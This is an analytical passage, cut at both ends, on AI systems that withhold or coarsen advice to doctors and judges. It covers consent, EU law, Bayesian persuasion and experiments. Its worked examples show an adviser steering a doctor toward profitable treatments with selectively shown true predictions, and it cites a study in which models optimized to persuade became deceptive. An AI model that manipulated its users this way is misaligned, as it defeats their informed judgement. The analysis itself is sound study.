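The Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, names information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of informed consent. Research rules generally add a right to withdraw.

To give informed consent, the doctor needs to know the policy's goal, what kinds of predictions it withholds and how often, whether it models her personally, and which errors it makes more likely. Noti and Chen's learned policy, for example, reduced false positives but increased false negatives, and someone who agreed only to "more accurate predictions" has not agreed to that trade-off.

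A hospital can check whether a decision-maker understands the AI's selective advice by asking her what an empty panel means. If she answers that the AI was unsure, she has misunderstood, even if she signed a consent form. She needs to know what to expect from the AI but doesn't need to understand its parameters, just as a patient can consent to an anesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain.

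For her consent to be voluntary, the doctor must have a reasonable alternative, such as seeing every prediction or working without the AI. An option to refuse means little if doctors who refuse get the worst shifts.

If the clinician could leave the policy in the middle of a case, withdrawing would work like pressing the button that reveals the advice. The hospital could instead make her withdrawal take effect from her next shift, which would hold her to her earlier commitment until then but still let her leave. Once she withdraws, the hospital should also stop using her past decisions to predict her mistakes.

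### Standing consent and consent in each case

With standing consent, a doctor agrees once to the whole policy. If the system instead asked her each time before withholding a prediction, the question would reveal much of the information being withheld, although asking each time sounds more respectful.

Suppose a doctor records a first diagnosis, and the AI disagrees with it in 20% of cases. The policy is to withhold half of the predictions that disagree with her and 5% of those that agree. In a thousand cases, the AI would ask her permission to withhold 100 predictions that disagree and 40 that agree, so when she sees the question, there is a 71% chance that the AI disagrees with her. If only two diagnoses are possible, she can guess the prediction, but she doesn't see the probability and explanation that might have helped her judge it.

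An empty panel gives the same hint under standing consent, but the hospital can make the hint weaker. If the system also hides a random 30% of the predictions it would have shown, 398 panels in a thousand will be empty, and 130 of those will hide a disagreement. The chance of disagreement behind an empty panel falls to 33%, but the system withholds 258 predictions that the policy had selected as worth showing. A system that asks permission could hide its reasons in the same way, but it would have to interrupt her 398 times.

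A weakness of standing consent is that she never sees the predictions she agreed to have withheld. The hospital could show them to her months later, alongside the biopsy results. That would be too late to help those patients, but before renewing her consent she could judge whether the policy had served her well.

### Who can refuse, and what they agreed to

A junior doctor who depends on the hospital for training and references may not feel able to refuse selective advice, while a judge with a secure post is freer to do so. Consent is therefore least reliable among the inexperienced staff whom a hospital may most want to protect from bad advice.

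The policy may also change after the doctor agrees to it. Writing about companion chatbots in *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object to deciding only once, at registration, whether a user is vulnerable, because a person who is not vulnerable in January may be by March. Consent can go out of date in the same way. A doctor might agree to a system that withholds 5% of its predictions and later find that it withholds 20%, having learned from her decisions. She could instead consent to limits, such as a fixed goal and a maximum share of withheld predictions, and the hospital would ask her again before exceeding them.

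The most serious gap is that the patient hasn't agreed to anything. The doctor can give up her own claim to see a prediction, but the patient bears the consequences if that was a mistake. Patients also decide about surgery based on what their doctors tell them, so if the system withholds a prediction from the doctor, the patient has to decide without it too.

Asking the affected person for consent doesn't always work. A defendant would want the judge to see his risk score only if it was low, so his answer would mostly reflect what he expected the score to be. Patients might well prefer the policy that leads to fewer wrong diagnoses if they had to choose before knowing which of them would be misdiagnosed. That is a good argument that the policy is fair, but it doesn't mean that any patient consented.

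### Collective agreement and ethics review

Doctors could negotiate through a union or professional body, which can demand the test results and refuse the policy without putting any one doctor's career at risk. German law gives works councils, the elected representatives of a company's employees, a say over technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance. That would probably include a reliance model built from individual doctors' diagnoses. But a collective agreement binds even the doctors who voted against it, and a body that represents doctors may care more about their workload than about which errors patients suffer.

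A hospital ethics committee can include patients and review the policy again as it changes. But its approval isn't consent, because the committee is letting the hospital go ahead even though some of the people involved have not agreed.

Committees may also find this kind of system hard to assess. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents training for ethics reviewers and engineers, designed partly because a survey had found that practitioners struggle to turn ethical requirements into design choices. One measure it lists is to correct, redesign or restrict AI that uses "unacceptable manipulative practices". A committee reviewing an advice policy would first have to decide whether the policy is such a practice. The training also covers measures that protect people but limit their autonomy, which is closer to the decision a hospital committee would face. Reviewers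 must explain why they accept that trade-off.

### What European law requires now

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
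| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans harmful manipulation and deception | Since February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information for deployers and human oversight | December 2, 2027 for listed uses, including courts; August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Gives affected people a right to an explanation | Formally since August 2, 2026, but it relies on a classification that applies from December 2, 2027 |
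| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Governs personal data, including profiling | Already applies |

High-risk systems already on the market before the 2027 and 2028 dates are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear whether an advice policy's continued learning from its users would count as a design change.

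### Could withholding true advice break the manipulation ban?

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions for the ban, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
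- The techniques aim to distort someone's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to anyone, or is reasonably likely to.

A hospital that uses an advice policy clearly meets the condition about use. It is less clear whether withholding a prediction is a deceptive technique. The Commission describes deception as presenting "false or misleading information", and it cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Displaying "no prediction available" when there is a prediction would be false. An empty panel could also mislead, depending on what the hospital had told its doctors.

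The informed-decision condition is the hardest to apply. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including how the AI system may affect the person's behavior. A critic could say that withholding a sound prediction removes some of that knowledge. The hospital could answer that the clinician in the earlier example is more accurate without the advice, so her ability to decide is hardly impaired. The Act refers to informed decisions, not correct ones, which supports the critic. But the Commission also says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

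Harm to patients counts under the ban, even though the system influenced the doctor. Withholding advice from the doctor leads to some wrong diagnoses but prevents more, and the ban's wording doesn't specify whether benefits to some people can offset harm to others.

A disclosed policy that makes diagnoses more accurate is therefore unlikely to break the ban. A secret policy that withheld signs of cancer to save money on tests could plausibly break it, even if everything on the screen were true. The Commission says the ban can also cover a system that learns manipulative techniques by itself, so nobody has to intend the manipulation. These are predictions about a law with little history. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission concluded in May 2026 that it was still too early to assess how the bans were working.

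Consent has only a limited role in this part of the law. In 2026, the EU amended the Act to ban AI-made intimate images of real people unless the person had given free, specific, informed and explicit consent, but the manipulation ban has no such exception. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, does protect lawful medical treatment and gives explicit consent as an example of the standards it must meet. However, this refers to patients receiving treatment such as psychotherapy, not to the doctors who provide it. According to the recital, people can also be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it, so disclosure is not a complete defense. Disclosure would still help a hospital, because the Commission recommends transparency and user control as safeguards.

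### Oversight, explanation and profiling

Article 13 will require the makers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. That information goes to the hospital, which would still have to pass it on to its doctors before they could give informed consent.

Article 14 supports the aim of an advice policy but complicates its method. It requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Withholding advice that people tend to over-rely on may reduce that bias. But the article also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it, and a doctor can't override a prediction she doesn't know about. Giving her the button that reveals withheld advice would be a safer answer for a hospital than arguing that the empty panel is the output.

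Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers listed high-risk uses, such as in courts, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The right also applies only if the decision rests on the system's output. If the system withheld a defendant's risk score, the court could argue that it owes the defendant no explanation because the judge decided without any output. The defendant could reply that withholding the score was part of the system's role.

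Data protection law protects the doctor as well as the patient. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, as a reliance model built for an individual doctor does. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the GDPR's fairness principle rules out processing that is unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. Secretly using a doctor's past mistakes to decide what advice she sees could violate that principle.

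The consent view is also hard to apply to employees under the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. A hospital would normally need another legal basis for modeling its doctors, such as a legitimate interest or a public task, and the doctors could then object to the processing.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It normally doesn't cover a doctor's diagnosis. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the rule can apply even when a person makes the final decision. A proposal to amend the GDPR had not become law by July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

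Under the GDPR, patients can generally ask for a copy of the personal data a hospital holds about them, and their doctors' consent to selective advice cannot remove that right. A stored prediction about a patient's illness is personal data, so a patient could obtain a prediction that the system had withheld from her doctor.

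## Can true information alone steer someone who reasons well?

A doctor who agrees to an advice policy, knowing how it selects predictions, can allow for the selection whenever she reads the panel. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that such knowledge gives only limited protection against being steered. In their model, a sender decides what evidence a receiver will see, and the receiver then makes a decision that matters to both of them. Both start with the same prior belief about how likely each possibility is. The sender fixes a signaling rule in advance, which sets how often each message appears in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, updates her belief correctly and does whatever is best by her own standard. The sender cannot lie about the result or hide it.

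### The prosecutor's investigation

In the paper's main example, which philosophers adapted into the BigFarm case described earlier, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The numbers are the same as in BigFarm. Both sides know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge, who wants correct verdicts, convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

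Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor could order an investigation that always reveals the truth, but he gets more convictions from a less precise one. His best investigation points to guilt for all 300 guilty defendants and for 300 of the 700 innocent ones, and clears the other 400. Half of the 600 defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

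| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Fully revealing | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The prosecutor cannot get more than 600 convictions, because only 300 defendants are guilty and at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

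A judge can know that 30% of defendants are guilty and still convict 60% of them without any error in reasoning. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the prior. She is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and puts guilt at 50% in the rest, which averages 30%. A prosecutor can't change that average, but she convicts whenever she puts guilt at 50% or more, so he arranges for her belief to just reach 50% as often as possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain this way whenever the receiver would not already do what the sender wants and a slight change in her belief would not alter her decision. Many yes-or-no decisions meet both conditions.

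As in the BigFarm case, the judge is right 70% of the time with or without the evidence. Evidence that leaves her at 50% between the two verdicts gives her no reason to prefer either, so it is worth nothing to her.

A stricter judge would do no better by her own standard. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates the 300 guilty defendants and about 33 innocent ones, so about 967 verdicts are correct. But that threshold means she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so to her the wrongful convictions are as bad as the 300 wrongful acquittals they replace.

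### An empty panel that steers

Suppose an AI can tell for certain whether a patient has a disease that 30% of patients have, and a doctor treats anyone whose chance of having it is at least 50%. If the hospital shares the doctor's goal, the AI shows her every prediction, and she treats only the 300 patients in every thousand who have the disease.

Now suppose the hospital earns money from each treatment. Its policy shows "no disease" for 400 of the 700 healthy patients and leaves the panel empty for the other 600 patients. The doctor knows this, works out that half the patients with an empty panel are ill, and treats all 600. Every prediction she sees is true. Telling her about the policy doesn't weaken its effect, because a doctor who thought an empty panel meant nothing would still put each patient's chance of illness at 30% and treat nobody.

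She judges 70% of patients correctly with or without the system, so a hospital that compared her only with unaided doctors would conclude that the policy did no harm. To see what she has lost, it would have to compare her with doctors who see every prediction, as Noti and Chen did in their experiment.

The doctor is partly protected if she has information of her own. Suppose she also examines each patient, and 60% of ill patients look ill, compared with 40% of healthy ones. The examination alone would not change her decisions, because even a patient who looks ill has only a 39% chance of being ill. But it would undermine the hospital's policy, because she would stop treating patients who had an empty panel and looked well. To get her to treat those patients too, the hospital must clear more healthy people, until 60% of the patients with an empty panel are ill. She then treats 500 patients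 instead of 600 and is right 80% of the time, even though the examination never changes what she does.

The hospital also has to keep to its rule after it learns which patients are ill. Deployed software usually does this automatically unless someone retrains it. Even a sender who cannot commit to a rule can sometimes do as well as one who can. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves this for cases where the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver, if she suspects him of hiding something, can respond in a way that the sender likes no better than the outcomes he is aiming for.

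### When an honest adviser would withhold

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes that in the classical model, where the receiver reasons perfectly, persuasion never leaves her worse off than she would be with no information. If an AI can show everything it knows to a doctor who reasons perfectly, a hospital that shares her goal has no reason to leave the panel empty, unless showing the advice is costly. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the model to information that is costly to produce.

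Apart from cost, then, withholding advice makes sense only if the doctor would misuse it or the hospital wants something she does not. She sees an empty panel in both cases, but training doctors to use predictions better should affect the two policies differently. A policy optimized for accuracy will show more predictions as doctors improve, provided it keeps collecting data on decisions made with the advice. That improvement gives no such reason to change a policy optimized for more treatments.

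The clinician described earlier who stops testing once a risk score reassures her is not an exception. She reasons well, but her goal differs from her patients' because she wants to save effort and they do not.

Different goals do not always lead to withholding. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who can fund a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, while the lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed, more extreme one. If the best policy for society has more than half the weight, the lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, he should fund none. How extreme the other policy is doesn't affect this choice, because he expects the same loss from it with or without a study. A hospital that wants slightly more treatment than the doctor does, but mostly wants the right patients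 treated, might likewise show her everything, so full disclosure does not prove that they share a goal.

### How much a self-interested adviser reveals

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, but a sender may have to give more useful information to a receiver who has several things to decide. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much in a simple model. An AI knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions that a person has to guess. She scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point each time she guesses yes, correctly or not, much like a system that profits from every test a doctor orders. As before, she knows the AI's signaling rule.

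Let R0 be her expected score without any message, and let Rmax be the highest score she can get under a rule that is best for the AI. The paper proves that

Rmax ≤ (n + R0) / 2

The AI's best rule can therefore close at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. She can always get at least half the questions right on average by choosing the more likely answer to each, so R0 is at least n/2 and Rmax is at most 1.5 times R0.

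The proof adds the two scores on each question. They sum to 1 if the true answer is no, whatever she guesses, and to at most 2 if it is yes. Over n questions, their combined expected score therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of true yes answers, so the higher the AI's expected score, the lower the maximum for hers.

The AI can also guarantee itself a fairly high score with a simple rule. It draws a second case at random from the same population and tells her that the real case is one of the two, without saying which. Wherever either case has a yes, the chance of a yes is at least 50%, so she guesses yes. (In the model, she breaks ties in the AI's favor.) The AI's score is then at least midway between the expected number of true yes answers and an upper limit on the number of yes guesses any rule could produce. Its best rule must score at least as high, so subtracting this score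 from the combined maximum gives the upper bound on her score.

If there is only one question, with a 30% chance of a yes, this is the prosecutor's problem again and she gains nothing. She also gains nothing from any number of questions if the answers are independent, because the AI can use the prosecutor's method on each one separately. If the answers are related, she learns something about the others from a message about one, and this can keep the AI from holding all her beliefs at 50%. In the paper's six-question example, she gets 3.1 answers right alone and 3.9 under the AI's best rule, about 1.26 times as many. She guesses yes five times on average, although only 2.9 of the true answers are yes. The paper leaves open whether this ratio of correct answers reaches 1.5 in any case.

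The bound limits how much she can gain but doesn't guarantee that she gains anything. It also assumes that the AI gives no weight to the truth. The lobbyist example shows that a sender who gives the truth enough weight may reveal everything.

### Competing advisers

A doctor may learn more if several AIs compete to advise her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, describe drug companies that each offer doctors an AI. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose two companies sell one drug each, and every patient needs one of the two. Each company values a prescription at the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the drug is its own. The average of the two companies' values is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so it ranks the drugs exactly as she does.

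The paper's condition is that the user's goal must be close to some weighted average of the advisers' goals. If it is, and she chooses the adviser that serves her best, competition gives her nearly as good a result as an adviser that fully shared her goal would.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the advisers have settled into an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its rule, and the doctor does worse than she would with an ideal adviser. Any company could switch to the ideal adviser's rule, and she would then choose that company. None wants to switch, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal adviser's. The present outcome must then score at least as high on the weighted average of their goals. But that average is her goal, and she would do better under the switch. If the average differs from her goal by at most ε, then by the same argument she does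 at most 2ε worse than with an ideal adviser.

Competition does not remove a bias that all the advisers share. If some patients need no drug, both companies still gain when the doctor prescribes one. The average of their goals then favors prescribing by 0.1, and under the theorem, the doctor could lose up to that amount.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a suitable average is likely to exist. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions to rate movies as an ordinary viewer would, then compared the results with real viewers' ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had about 71% less squared error than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set. But the model was always told to imitate ordinary viewers, whereas drug companies have commercial reasons to err in the same direction.

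*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models several users with different goals who consult the competing advisers. If advisers can tailor their rules to each user, competition still serves everyone well under a similar condition. If each adviser has to use one public rule for all users, the advisers can settle into an equilibrium in which they reveal almost nothing. A company that dislikes what some users would do with a piece of information may withhold it from everyone, even though it would help them all. The courts' practice of using one rule for everyone could therefore be harmful if hospitals copied it.

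Competition can also make advisers less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. Misaligned behavior emerged even when the models were told to stay truthful. This result probably differs from the theorem's because these audiences reward whatever appeals to them, while the doctor in the theorem knows each adviser's rule and judges it by her results. In practice, the hospital usually chooses the system, so competition would serve the hospital's goal first.

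### When the receiver does not know the rule

All these results assume that the receiver knows the signaling rule, which is their main limitation. Users of an adaptive advice policy usually don't know its rule, and the best rules can be hard to explain. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, give the example of a school that grades students on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants employers to hire them. Its best rule gives an A to everyone above 77.5 and everyone below 2.5. Including the weakest students lowers the A group's average to 80, the minimum that the better employer accepts. If the school had to use simple grade bands, it could always get at least half the payoff of the best rule with the same number of grades. A hospital required to use policies that doctors can understand would therefore face a limited loss, but the loss could still be large.

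A doctor who doesn't know how an AI selects the findings it shows her can end up worse off than with no advice. Suppose the AI has two test findings for each patient. Each is positive in 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, independently of the other. The AI shows her one finding, and picks a positive one whenever it can. If 30% of patients are ill and she assumes the AI chose at random, she will put the chance of illness after a positive finding at 53% and treat. But 96% of ill patients and 51% of healthy ones have at least one positive finding, so the real chance is 45%.

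| What the doctor sees and knows | Patients treated per 1,000 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No findings | 0 | 70.0% |
| Both findings | 255 | 82.9% |
| One finding, and she knows the rule | 0 | 70.0% |
| One finding, and she assumes a random choice | 645 | 63.1% |

Explaining the policy to the doctor stops it from working here, because it depends on her not knowing the rule. The policy with the empty panels worked only because she understood it, so disclosure does not protect her from a policy designed for someone who knows the rule.

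Not knowing the rule a system uses to choose which facts to show can hurt a decision-maker even when the system shares her goal. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) considers a system that can show only some of the facts about a case. Suppose a case has two yes-or-no facts, and the system shows the first when they match and the second when they differ. A person who knows this rule can always work out the hidden fact, while anyone else has to guess it. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for people who know the rule can do arbitrarily badly with people who ignore it.

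Doctors could learn what they need from past cases. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models receivers who estimate the rule from experience. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a trusted third party publishes past recommendations together with what turned out to be true. The receiver can learn how far to trust each recommendation without discovering the rule behind it. Likewise, a doctor would only need to know how many patients with an empty panel turned out to be ill.

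Zhang and Li assume that the sender cannot tamper with the records and that the process generating them stays the same. With 100 audited cases, the doctor could estimate the share of patients who are ill when the panel is empty with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to tell 50% from 30%. But if the system retrains every month on her latest decisions, those cases may come from a rule it no longer uses.

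## Does withholding advice produce better decisions than showing all of it?

In the earlier example, showing the clinician all the advice leads to 40 extra misdiagnoses per thousand patients, and anyone who defends her claim to see it has to explain why that harm is justified. If she did equally well either way, respecting her autonomy by showing everything would take only a little of her time, and even a weak objection to manipulation or paternalism would be enough to justify it.

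Which policy works better matters a good deal unless you think it is always wrong to steer a doctor. Experimental results are mixed. Selecting advice had a small advantage in Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment, but in later work on other tasks the advantage has ranged from none to clear.

### When full showing is best

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to predict the best policy from fairly little data. Suppose an AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true, and its estimates are calibrated, so 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. The researchers measure V(x), which is how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing x. The value of showing has the same symbol but is a different quantity.

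Now suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements at 60% and the other half at 80%. It could show people each estimate. It could also blur them by showing 70% for every statement, which is accurate for the set as a whole. The better choice depends on the shape of V:

| Shape of V | V(0.6) | V(0.7) | V(0.8) | Accuracy if shown | Accuracy if blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66% | 70% | 78% | 72% | 70% |
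| Dip at 0.8 | 66% | 70% | 64% | 65% | 70% |

A curve is convex if it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. If V is convex, people gain more from the sharper estimates than they lose from the vaguer ones, so showing all of the advice is best. V can dip if a confident estimate makes people check less carefully without making them follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which people with a more precise AI relaxed so much that they did worse than people with a less precise one.

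Hiding the estimate is an extreme form of blurring, because a person who doesn't see it can rely only on the average. A convex V is therefore a reason against hiding the estimate too. This assumes that a figure of 70% has the same effect whether it is the AI's exact estimate or an average of 60% and 80%.

V also shows when people would do better to copy the AI. If the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, copying it gives the right answer 80% of the time. An ideal reasoner who sees the estimate can't do worse than that, but real people can.

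### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they saw probability estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone.

Although the averages were similar, the results differed greatly depending on the AI's estimate. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly added information. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity.

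The researchers used this curve to predict how five policies would perform. They then tested the policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements per policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, with no estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, with every estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, with one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
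| AI decides confident cases; people see estimates in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people see no individual estimates in the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. When people made all the decisions, they did clearly better when shown all the AI's estimates than when shown none. They did equally well with exact figures and with rough estimates, which sorted statements into three groups and gave the average for each. On this evidence, hiding a fact-checking system's estimates brings no gain in accuracy that a deployer could weigh against people's claim to see them.

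People still made poor use of what they saw, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to underrate the AI would add only 0.1. This suggests trying to improve decisions without withholding advice, such as by telling people how often they are wrong when they feel sure, though the experiment did not test such a remedy.

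The 2026 revision also estimates what would happen with a better AI. It assumes that people would respond to any given probability as they did before, but takes the probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of statements correctly. The best mixed policy leaves 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people saw every estimate and made every decision, they would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than Sol alone. Leaving every decision to people therefore loses more accuracy when the AI is better, but the case for hiding estimates from them is no stronger, because V is still convex.

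### Radiologists with and without an AI

Showing all the advice worked less well with professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

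The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI never used, improved their accuracy.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when they saw a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and worse when they saw an uncertain one. The experiment did not test a hospital policy of showing the confident predictions and hiding the uncertain ones. Radiologists read whole blocks of patients either with the AI or without it, so they never had to interpret a missing prediction. Under such a policy, they could infer from a missing prediction that the AI was uncertain, and they might misuse that information too.

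The researchers instead recommend dividing cases among the AI, radiologists, and radiologists with the AI. Even where the AI's confident predictions helped, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who had seen them. They calculate that for one common finding, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and work without the AI in most of those. The August 2026 version concludes that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI". Radiologists would work with the AI on many more cases if they learned to combine its predictions correctly with their own judgment.

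About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so hiding it from everyone would hurt many of them. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit. A later analysis by Martin, which the paper cites, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

### Evidence for selecting the cases

Giacchetta and colleagues tested their learned policy on recorded decisions from two tasks. On the emails, showing all the advice lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while the policy reached about 81% when it could show advice in at most 30% of cases. At higher limits it mistakenly showed more harmful advice, and accuracy fell slightly below 79%. In the other task, people identified what was in a distorted image, and the advice was a short list of likely answers. Showing all the advice raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and the policy reached about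 86% with a limit of 90%. At these limits, selecting advice gave accuracy about 5 points higher than showing all of it on the emails and 1 point higher on the images.

Two user studies followed, in which 545 people each classified 20 items. The policy chose when to give advice to some participants, while others chose when to request it. Some groups could get advice on at most 6 items, and others on at most 14.

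| Task | Policy chose | Participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Images: accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Images: advice followed | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: accuracy | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: advice followed | 85% | 96% |

The policy's advantage over people's own choices was statistically significant on images, but the difference in accuracy on emails could easily be due to chance. Neither study included a group that saw all the advice, so they cannot show whether selecting advice beats showing all of it. They are more informative about the button that reveals withheld advice, since requesting advice is much like pressing it. On emails, people who could ask did as well as people who relied on the policy. On images, people allowed up to 14 pieces of advice scored 83%, against 74% for those allowed 6, a gap much larger than the policy's advantage.

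People followed email advice less often when they had not asked for it. If they had always followed the advice the policy gave them, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen it. Another possible reason is that people ask for advice when they are unsure, and so are more willing to accept it. The studies were too limited to distinguish between these explanations.

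### Showing less detail

A system can also give advice in every case but leave out some detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan specialists, who earned a bonus for approving loans that borrowers repaid on time and rejecting the others. Since both kinds of mistake cost them the same, they should have approved any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment.

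Suppose a specialist is too cautious and approves only loans that the AI scores above 60%. If she sees exact scores, she wrongly rejects loans between 50% and 60%. If she sees only that a score is above 50%, she may reason that loans in this group have an average repayment chance of, say, 75%, and approve them all, including those she would otherwise have rejected. The message is true, and the lender can tell her exactly what it means.

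In the experiment, specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% did not work as well. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% message than with the exact score. Given a choice, more than half preferred a simple message or no AI to the full score, so they might well consent if a lender asked to show them the simpler display.

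The system that Guo and Spiess study can also do better by showing only some of the facts about a case than by showing all of them. If users consider why the system chose those facts, finding its best policy can be computationally intractable, even if it shows only one fact. Finding the best policy is much easier for naive users, who take the facts at face value, because the system can check how each set of facts would change their estimate.

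Suppose a house is worth $300,000, the average for its area. A new kitchen adds $30,000 to its value and a small garden takes off $30,000. If there is room for only one fact, either would move a naive buyer $30,000 away from the right price, so the system should show neither. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, a policy that chose up to ten facts for each home did better than one that revealed all 43. The users were mathematical models, and real buyers may interpret the facts differently.

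### Why the results differ

The specialists' own reading of a loan application added no information about repayment beyond the AI's score, so their best strategy was to follow the AI, and a blunt message makes that easier. Fact-checkers could look things up, and an exact probability helped them weigh what they found. The fact-checking data fit this explanation, because when Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from correct answers to getting people to follow the AI, the best design was also a two-way message.

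Whether withholding advice helps also depends on how people misuse it. The radiology paper by Agarwal and colleagues shows that, in its model, hiding predictions cannot help someone whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight. A prediction moves her belief in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever it changes her decision, an ideal reasoner would have made the same change. A blunter message might still help her, as it did the loan specialists. But someone who gives the AI too much weight, or counts the same evidence twice, can change her belief too much and may do better without the prediction. A hospital that wants to withhold advice therefore needs evidence that its doctors make the second kind of mistake.

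The policies also use different information. The fact-checking analysis uses only the AI's probability, whereas Giacchetta and colleagues' policy uses the content of each case. Showing all the advice could be the best policy based on probabilities alone even if advice makes decisions worse on some recognizable type of statement.

### Letting the AI decide

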